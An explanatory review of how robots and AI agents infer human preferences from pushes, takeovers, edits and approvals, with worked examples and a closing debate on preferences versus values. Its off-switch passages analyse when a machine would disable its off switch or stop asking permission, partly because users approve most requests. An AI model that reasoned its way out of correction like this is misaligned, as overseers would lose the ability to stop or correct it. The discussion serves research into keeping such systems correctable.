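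In factories, the employer usually also helps decide how a robot should move. A worker may push a robot arm away because it feels too close, while a production engineer wants the shortest path. A changed path may also require a new safety assessment, which gives employers a reason to stop the robot from learning during a shift.

Allison Sauppé and Bilge Mutlu published a study in 2015 of a collaborative robot at three manufacturing sites. They found that workers related to the robot as a social being and relied on cues about its next move to feel safe near it. This fits the laboratory finding that people notice whether they can anticipate a robot. But Sauppé and Mutlu studied working relationships, so their findings are not evidence that a robot can infer workers' preferences from physical contact.

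### How working robots learn from interventions

Robots that already learn from interventions mostly use them to get better at their tasks. Sirius, which Huihan Liu and colleagues introduced in 2022, is an early example. A robot does most of the work while a human operator watches and takes over when it gets into difficulty. The robot then learns by imitation from the recordings, but some moments count for more than others. It maximises

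$$\sum_i w_i\log\pi(a_i\mid s_i)$$

where $\pi(a_i\mid s_i)$ is the probability that its control program, or policy, would choose the recorded action $a_i$ in situation $s_i$, and $w_i$ is the weight on that moment. If interventions make up 10% of the recording and the designer wants them to make up half of what the robot learns from, each gets a weight of 5. The robot's own actions just before an intervention get little or no weight, because the operator presumably stepped in because of them.

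Liu and colleagues describe these weights as an approximation of human trust, but in practice the weights require only the weaker assumption that operators usually take over when the task is about to fail. Sirius's developers report that its success rate on real robots was 27% higher than that of the best earlier methods.

π*0.6, which the company Physical Intelligence presented in November 2025, also learns from attempts that nobody corrects. One neural network estimates how long the robot still needs to finish its task, with a large penalty for failure. The robot can then judge a stretch of behaviour by

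$$A = T_{\text{before}} - t - T_{\text{after}}$$

Here $T_{\text{before}}$ and $T_{\text{after}}$ are the estimated times remaining at the start and end of the stretch, and $t$ is the stretch's duration. Suppose the robot expects to need another 60 seconds to fold a shirt, and five seconds later it expects to need another 50. Then $A$ is 5, so those movements were better than expected. If the second estimate were 58 seconds, $A$ would be −3.

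During training, the robot learns which behaviour goes with a "good" label and which with a "bad" one. Corrections by a human operator always receive the good label. Once the robot is in use, its designers ask it for behaviour that goes with the good label. Physical Intelligence reported that the method more than doubled the amount of work done and roughly halved the failure rate on some of its hardest tasks, including making espresso and folding laundry.

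Both systems learn what their operators and designers count as success, which covers little of what users want beyond basics such as not dropping the coffee. For example, if someone wants their laundry folded slowly and quietly while a baby sleeps, π*0.6's measure counts the extra time against the robot. A person could change the definition of success for their own home, but they would have to know what they wanted and state it, which the noisy-rational methods are meant to make unnecessary.

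Some newer systems do without this training. In *HomeBody*, Huh, Gu and colleagues (2026) connected one of OpenAI's general-purpose Astra models to a Unitree G1 humanoid robot with a small library of skills, such as walking, grasping and opening drawers. The robot first explored and mapped an unfamiliar kitchen. It could then gather coffee bags, throw away cartons, and fetch medicine from a drawer it had seen earlier, with no training specific to that kitchen.

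The person expressed their wishes through requests such as "I forgot my medicine, can you get it for me?" These demonstrations covered only two tasks in one kitchen, but they suggest that robots may soon need fewer human corrections to complete ordinary chores. A larger share of the remaining corrections would then be about personal preferences.

### Home humanoids in late 2026

Companies have started to put humanoid robots into people's homes, but human operators still do much of the work. Tau Robotics began offering robot cleaning in San Francisco at the end of July 2026. Tau's chief executive, Alex Koch, says in ABC News' *San Francisco company offers cleaning service using humanoid robots* (2026) that AI cannot yet fully control a humanoid, so a person operates each robot from a central location with help from AI. The pilot was open to 1,000 households, and each robot cost $50,000 to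 make, according to CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen*.

In October, Nathan Frandino's Reuters report *Can a humanoid robot clean your house?* described a San Francisco cleaning service as a bet that humanoids can cope with cluttered, unpredictable homes where earlier machines struggled. *MIT Technology Review Tests Humanoid Robot Cleaning Service in San Francisco* (Newsroom America, 2026) summarises two visits that the magazine's reporter booked. On the first visit, the robot had trouble with the front stairs, stalled repeatedly and left early, which the company blamed on overheating equipment at the operator's end. The second visit went better, although the robot left taps dripping and knocked things over.

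The reporter found the robots thorough but slow. For tasks like making beds and folding laundry, the robot copies a human pilot's movements. Tau's co-founder Cornelia Weinzierl said the robot could already vacuum and mop without help. The company had completed only a couple of hundred cleanings by early November. Maxam (2026) reported in December, in *San Francisco residents can now book humanoid robots for regular home cleaning*, that the operator decides when to let a robot do a task alone and when to take over.

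Ken Goldberg, a robotics professor at Berkeley, had told ABC News in July that he would be very surprised if the robots could do anything close to a useful job of cleaning a house. The test suggests that they can do a fairly useful job when a person controls them, but it provides little evidence of how well they would clean on their own.

NEO, a humanoid from the Norwegian-American company 1X, relies on operators too. It costs about $20,000. In July, Mielnik (2026) expected it to reach American homes at the end of the year, in *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód*. The Russian magazine Computerra reported in October that NEO was on sale but that an operator in a virtual-reality headset controlled it (*Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом*, 2026). However, 钟 (2026) reports in *1X NEO机器人手部大升级* that AI handles some tasks and remote operators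 do the rest. The company wants to enter homes early to collect data and gradually make the robot more autonomous.

It is less clear how the Chinese home trials work. *China's first general-purpose humanoid robot undergoes real-home trials* (Shen and Du, 2026), published in June in the state newspaper Global Times, reported that the first 100 SeeLight S1 robots had entered household testing. The demonstration it describes took place in a model apartment in Wuhan, where one robot served a simple breakfast in under eight minutes and another put away laundry. The robots had learned these chores in less than a month of on-site training. Zhu Zheng, who runs the SeeLight brand, said trials would open to real households, including homes with children and elderly people, in the third quarter of the year.

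Zhu also said that the robot interprets spoken requests, plans its own actions and continues to learn in use. Shen and Du do not report whether operators ever controlled it remotely, so we can't tell from their article how autonomous it was. They cite reports that people who had tried robot housekeeping services waited more than five minutes for a robot to tidy four books, and more than ten for it to fold one piece of clothing.

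### Whose preferences do the recordings contain?

Tau trains later, more independent robots on data from its cleanings. When a pilot takes over, the recording shows that the pilot thought the robot needed help. The pilot works for the company, does not live in the home, and may be trying to finish on time or avoid breakages. The data will show that a household wants its plates stacked in a particular order only if somebody tells the pilot and the pilot complies.

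The formula for predicting interventions shows how misleading this could be. Suppose the threshold and the person's erraticness are both 1, as before, and the robot stacks the plates in a way that the resident dislikes by 2 units and the pilot doesn't mind. The resident would step in 84% of the time and the pilot 16% of the time. If the pilot does nothing and a learning program mistakes this for the resident's decision, it will go from even odds to 84% confidence that the resident doesn't mind.

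Pilots' movements also reflect their equipment. A pause caused by overheating could look the same in a recording as one caused by caution. A claw hand may force the pilot to pick up a glass in a way that neither the pilot nor the resident would choose. As with demonstrations on a heavy arm, more recordings would not fix this.

Combining data from many homes also causes problems when households have different preferences. Suppose 70% of households want their cushions upright, 30% want them flat, and pilots always follow each household's wishes. A robot that copies the most common action will stand the cushions up in every home, including the 30% that want them flat. If the recordings identify the household, the robot could instead start from the most common arrangement and adjust it for each home.

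Pilots' corrections are probably still a good way to teach a robot what most people agree on, such as turning the taps off. For other preferences, companies could record who made each correction and why, and let residents make some themselves, though residents might hold back. Mielnik notes that remote operation raises doubts about privacy, and the man in the feeding study ate at a different pace because other people were there. A resident who knows that a stranger is watching through the robot's cameras may put up with badly stacked plates to end the visit sooner.

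## What carries over to other AI systems meant to act on human values?

A company that trains robots on its pilots' corrections needs to know whose wishes those corrections express, and a company that trains software on its users' edits and approvals has the same problem. The theory that connects these cases is older than most of the robot studies. In 2016, Anca Dragan, who later helped invent the update rule for pushes, co-wrote two papers about machines that serve a person without knowing exactly what that person wants.

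### A reward that only the person knows

In ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, a machine watches people, infers their reward function and acts on it. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out two flaws in using this method to give machines the right goals. A robot that adopted the reward function of a person who wants coffee in the morning would try to get coffee for itself, when it should only learn that the person wants it. The method also assumes that people act as efficiently as they would alone, so it does not account for people who act differently to teach the robot.

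Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning treats the problem as a game with two players, a person and a robot. Both receive the same reward, $R(s,a^H,a^R;\theta)$, which depends on the state of the world $s$, the person's action $a^H$ and the robot's action $a^R$. Only the person knows the reward's weights $\theta$, so the robot keeps a belief about them and updates it by watching the person. Nobody has to program the robot to learn or tell the person to teach, because learning and teaching both raise the shared reward.

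Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an example with office supplies. Suppose a staple is worth 0.51 to the person and a paperclip 0.49. The person makes two items while the robot watches, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. The robot assumes that the person is simply making the most valuable items they can:

| The person makes | Value of those items | The robot then makes | Value of the robot's items | Total |
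|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50 | 51 |

By giving up 0.02 at the start, the person gains 4.1 later. The best way to teach the robot therefore differs from the best way to do the task. In a simulated navigation task with 500 random sets of weights, robots also had significantly lower regret after demonstrations designed to teach than after expert ones. A program computed those demonstrations, so the test doesn't show that people teach this way. If they do, someone who knows a robot arm well might push it further than they want it to go, and a robot that took the push literally would overestimate how far they want it to move.

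The best solution to the game assumes that the two players can agree on a strategy in advance, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept is unrealistic. It was also very slow to compute. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) introduced a method that needs exponentially less computation and doesn't require the person to be rational. But the game still assumes that the person knows $\theta$ from the start, which real people may not.

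### When a person reaches for the off switch

The other 2016 paper, *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues), is about why a machine would let anyone turn it off. The robot in the game can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide.

Suppose the action has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to the person and a 40% chance of costing them 10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the person always decides correctly, asking is worth 6, because they allow the good action and stop the bad one. If they make the wrong decision with probability $e$, asking is worth

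$$6(1-e)-4e=6-10e$$

which is better than acting at once as long as the person is wrong less than 40% of the time. But if the robot is already 95% sure that the action is good, acting at once is worth 9 and asking is worth $9.5-10e$. The robot then has a reason to ask only if the person is wrong less than 5% of the time.

Whether a robot lets a person switch it off depends on how uncertain it is about what the person wants and on how good the person's judgement is. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer its passenger an off switch. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when people are not fully rational, a machine will disable its off switch unless it is uncertain about what they want. Many robots that learn from pushes lack this uncertainty because they store only their best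 estimate of a person's preference weights. That is harmless in an arm that gives way when pushed, but it would matter in a system that could prevent people from correcting it.

### The options a person could have chosen

Jeon and colleagues use the term "reward-rational choice" for their idea that almost any human act can be read as a choice. The robot needs a set of options and a rule, called a grounding function, that turns each option into a trajectory. For example, an off switch gives a person two options, pressing it or not, which the rule turns into the robot stopping where it is or completing its plan.

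What a person could have said instead also matters when they give instructions in words. A robot that stands still has obeyed "Do not go into the water", but a person who wanted it to stand still would have said so. The type of feedback a person chooses can be informative too. Someone who switches the robot off when they could have nudged it probably thinks a nudge would not have been enough.

All of this depends on the robot assuming the right options. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, describe a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging because they haven't noticed the cheap, plain packet with more peanuts in it. Suppose a robot thinks it equally likely that the shopper wants good value or likes flashy packaging. To the first kind of shopper, the flashy packet is worth 1 and the plain one 3. To the second, the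 values are the other way round. Buying nothing is worth 0 to both. With $\beta$ set to 1, the noisy-rational formula gives:

| Options the robot assumes | Chance of buying the flashy packet if the shopper wants value | Chance if they like flashy packaging | Robot's belief that they like flashy packaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either packet | 12% | 88% | 88% |
| The flashy packet or nothing | 73% | 95% | 57% |
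| Only the flashy packet | 100% | 100% | 50% |

The shopper makes the same purchase in every row. A robot that assumes the shopper compared both packets becomes confident in a false conclusion, while a robot that has the information that the shopper saw only one packet learns little or nothing from the purchase.

Freedman and colleagues found that a robot can even learn the opposite of what a person prefers. In one simulation, a person could choose only between two bad routes through lava and took the slightly better one. The robot didn't consider the worse route and assumed that several shorter, safer routes were available, so it concluded that the person liked long routes through lava. Across 24 random cases of this kind, the average regret was 2.06, compared with 0.23 or less for the two most similar kinds of error. The median was zero, so a few cases with high regret account for much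 of that average.

Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers should assume too many options rather than too few, which makes the worst case less likely. This advice has limits. In the peanut example, the robot goes wrong by assuming an option that the shopper never considered.

### Learning from edits to text

Someone who rewrites part of an AI system's draft is correcting the system much as a person corrects a robot arm. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) describes a writing assistant that learns from such edits. After each edit, a language model writes a short description of the preference that would explain it, such as "bullet points, brief", and the assistant stores this description with the document. For a new document, the assistant finds the most similar earlier ones, combines their descriptions and adds the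 result to its instructions.

The researchers measured the user's effort by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the user inserted, deleted or replaced. The table gives the totals over 200 documents, using the best version of the method for each task:

| What the assistant used | Edits to summaries | Edits to emails |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 48,269 | 31,103 |
| One preference for every document, learned early on | 65,218 | 24,562 |
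| Preferences from similar documents | 32,974 | 8,391 |
| The user's true preferences | 6,573 | 1,851 |

Learning from similar documents reduced editing by about a third for summaries and nearly three quarters for emails. Applying one preference to every document made the summaries worse than not learning at all.

However, the user was another copy of GPT-4, with a preset preference for each kind of document. It never missed a problem because of tiredness or accepted a poor draft to meet a deadline. In a small test, three people edited a mix of 20 summaries. They left 60% of the assistant's summaries unchanged, compared with 77% of those written with the true preference. But the researchers had told them which preference to apply, so their objective was also assigned.

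If the user barely edits a draft, the assistant also treats that as confirmation of the preference it used to write the draft. This makes sense if the user read the draft and could easily have changed it, but a user in a hurry may have sent it only to meet a deadline. *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples* (2025) instead infers preferences from text that people wrote themselves. Such text is closer to a demonstration, so it could mislead an assistant when people want the assistant to write differently from how they do.

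### Approvals and interruptions

Millions of people now supervise software agents that write code or run commands for them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, let it work without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn lasts from when the agent starts work until it stops), compared with 5% for newer users.

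A program that treated interruptions as a sign of distrust would infer that people trust the agent less as they gain experience, even though they also give it more freedom. Anthropic explains that new users rarely need to interrupt because they check each action beforehand, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. The robot experiment at Yale gave a similar reason for caution, because people made more unneeded corrections to the better robot. But the Yale group decided who worked with which robot, whereas people who go on to use Claude Code 750 times may have differed from other users from the start.

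Users often interrupted for reasons other than a complaint about the agent's last action. In 32% of cases, they were adding technical information or correcting the agent, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In 7% they already had enough help, and in another 7% they wanted to take the next step themselves. A Claude model sorted the interruptions into these categories, so the percentages are approximate.

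Approvals are even weaker evidence of what people want. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission. To test how carefully people read these requests, the company had 1,053 paid testers use the agent and replaced one request in each session with an obviously dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

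People in the Yale experiment missed at most about 11% of the robot's failures, whereas the testers missed 86% of dangerous commands. By the formula for learning from silence, people leaving the robot alone reduced the odds that it was failing by a factor of at least eight. If the testers approved safe commands 97% of the time, the rate at which ordinary users approve requests in general, their approval reduced the odds that a command was dangerous by only 11%.

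The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Anthropic also used the study to support replacing most requests with an automated check, which gave it an interest in showing that people approve too readily. Still, the drop over a session suggests habit had a real effect. Simon Willison, a software developer who commented on the study, agrees that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't make an agent safe.

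In the off-switch game, such approvals can remove a machine's reason to ask. For the machine that is 95% sure its action is good, with 10 to gain or lose, acting at once is worth 9. Asking is worth only about 8.8 if the user allows 97% of good actions and 86.4% of bad ones. One response is to ask less often, about decisions that people will examine. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of its requests to carry out single actions. Some of the rejected plans may be requests for improvements, but the difference suggests that people read plans more carefully.

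### Where the comparison with robots breaks down

An edit to a document has no equivalent of the force of a push. The number of changed words is a poor substitute, because deleting a page takes seconds, while adding the word "not" to a contract may follow an hour of thought. An assistant that judged importance by the number of changed words would wrongly rank the deleted page above the added "not".

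People also correct a robot arm while they watch it move, and they can usually see when it is about to fail. A software agent's mistakes may stay hidden. For example, a summary can read well but contain a false figure, and a program can pass its tests but leak private data. If the user does not intervene, they may have approved of the result or may not have noticed a problem. Later evidence, such as whether the user undid the agent's work after a week, could help distinguish these cases.

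When a person teaches a robot arm in their kitchen, a mistaken inference affects one household, but when a company trains a single language model on everyone's feedback, its mistakes affect every user. Gao and colleagues avoid this by leaving the model unchanged and storing each user's preferences separately. This works for preferences such as wanting bullet points, but someone must still decide how the model handles requests that could harm other people.

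### Are preferences the right target?

Inferring preferences from behaviour has advantages over writing down a goal. If designers reward a vacuum robot for cleaning up dirt, it gets the most reward by dumping the dirt and cleaning it up again, a mistake its owner would notice immediately. People's choices also contain information about trade-offs they could not put into numbers. Learning from those choices relies on people's own judgement instead of the designer's, and uncertainty about preferences gives the machine a reason to accept correction.

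There is also a mathematical argument for combining the preferences of many people. The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that under certain conditions an AI system's utility function must be a weighted sum of everyone else's:

$$U(x)=w_1U_1(x)+w_2U_2(x)+\dots+w_nU_n(x)$$

Here $U_i(x)$ is how much person $i$ values outcome $x$, and $w_i$ is the weight on that person. The theorem holds if the people and the system all obey the standard axioms of rational choice, the people have the same beliefs, and the system prefers whatever everyone prefers. The theorem doesn't determine what the weights should be.

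Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, reject preferences as the target of AI alignment. They argue that a preference ranks options but leaves out the reasons for the ranking. Without those reasons, a system can't tell how someone would want it to act in an unfamiliar situation. People may also have no ranking for some options. A person choosing between poverty in a democracy and material security without political freedom may prefer neither, yet not be indifferent between them. A utility function cannot represent this because it must give each option a number.

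Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also point out that people's preferences change over time and depend on social norms, some of which are oppressive. They therefore propose that AI systems follow standards suited to their roles, such as those of a good assistant, and that everyone affected should help negotiate those standards. Suppose someone who has trouble swallowing keeps pushing a feeding robot to go faster. A robot aligned with their preferences would give speed more weight, but one that followed the standards of a good carer might explain the risk and refuse to exceed a safe pace, while still letting the person decide what to eat and when.

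One reply is to add roles and norms to the reward function as extra features. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) accepts that preference models can technically represent much of social life this way, but argues that they explain it badly. Someone may keep a promise because they made it, without getting any benefit that a reward term could represent. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that a concept like helpfulness is hard to reduce to a measurable feature, because judging whether an act was helpful requires working out what the other person was trying to do. A poor explanation may do little harm if a system only has to predict choices in familiar settings, but it matters more when the system has to apply a norm in a new one.

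*Position* (2026) also rejects preferences as the target but questions the proposed remedy, because people with harmful values could negotiate harmful standards. It proposes a minimum standard that is not open to negotiation, and acknowledges that this would rule out many preferences people really have. Someone would still have to set that minimum, so people would then disagree about what it should be.

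The two sides are closer in practice than in theory. Companies commonly train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare answers and a reward model learns to predict their choices. These people usually judge whether the answers are helpful, harmless or true, not which they would personally like to receive. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that models trained this way already learn a standard for a role, and that the comparisons are evidence of that standard. They also expect a good assistant to learn each user's preferences.

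Many researchers don't distinguish preferences from values. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* reviewed 94 papers and found that most never defined values and relied on "preferences" instead. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, also describes the assumption that a machine aligned with preferences is aligned with values. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) adds that training data reflects a single period, so a model can keep following preferences that its users have since abandoned.

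The objection hardly affects a robot that learns how high to carry a cup. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept reward learning for narrow tasks where people readily trade one thing against another, such as buying groceries. The objection has more force against the idea that the same method would eventually learn a person's values if given more data.

### From cup heights to moral values

A preference about how high a robot holds a cup is much narrower than a moral value. The person who pushes the cup down can see it, dislikes its height at once, mostly affects only themselves and doesn't expect to have to justify the change to others. A moral judgement may concern people who are absent, and the person making it may later decide that they were wrong.

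In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) offer some evidence that one method can handle both small and large choices. Their method finds the considerations that matter in a set of choices and describes each in words, so that people can read and change what the model has inferred about them. They tested it on moral dilemmas with 450 people and on film choices with 449. In both experiments, using these considerations improved the model's predictions of choices it had not seen, and people's own changes improved the predictions further.

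But the two experiments were separate, so they don't show that someone's choice of films reveals anything about their morals. A correct prediction doesn't show that the person would stand by the choice. Predictions also can't establish what people value, because the same behaviour fits many combinations of values and mistakes.

A better test would follow the same people from small preferences to moral ones. For example, a host could correct a robot as it serves dinner. The host first adjusts how high the robot carries the host's cup, then keeps the robot away from a guest's laptop, and then changes how it shares out the last of the soup. Finally, the robot offers wine to a guest whom the host has promised to help stop drinking. Researchers could check whether weights learned from the earlier corrections predict the later ones, and whether the same people correct the robot differently when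 they are guests. They could also show the hosts the reasons the robot inferred and ask whether they agree, then ask again a week later, after the hosts have heard the guests' views.

If a single set of weights predicted all of this, preferences would look like a better model of values than Zhi-Xuan and colleagues allow. If the predictions failed whenever people changed roles or had made a promise, a robot would need to represent roles and promises directly. With either result, the researchers would also have to ask the guests before concluding that the robot ought to share the soup as the host prefers.
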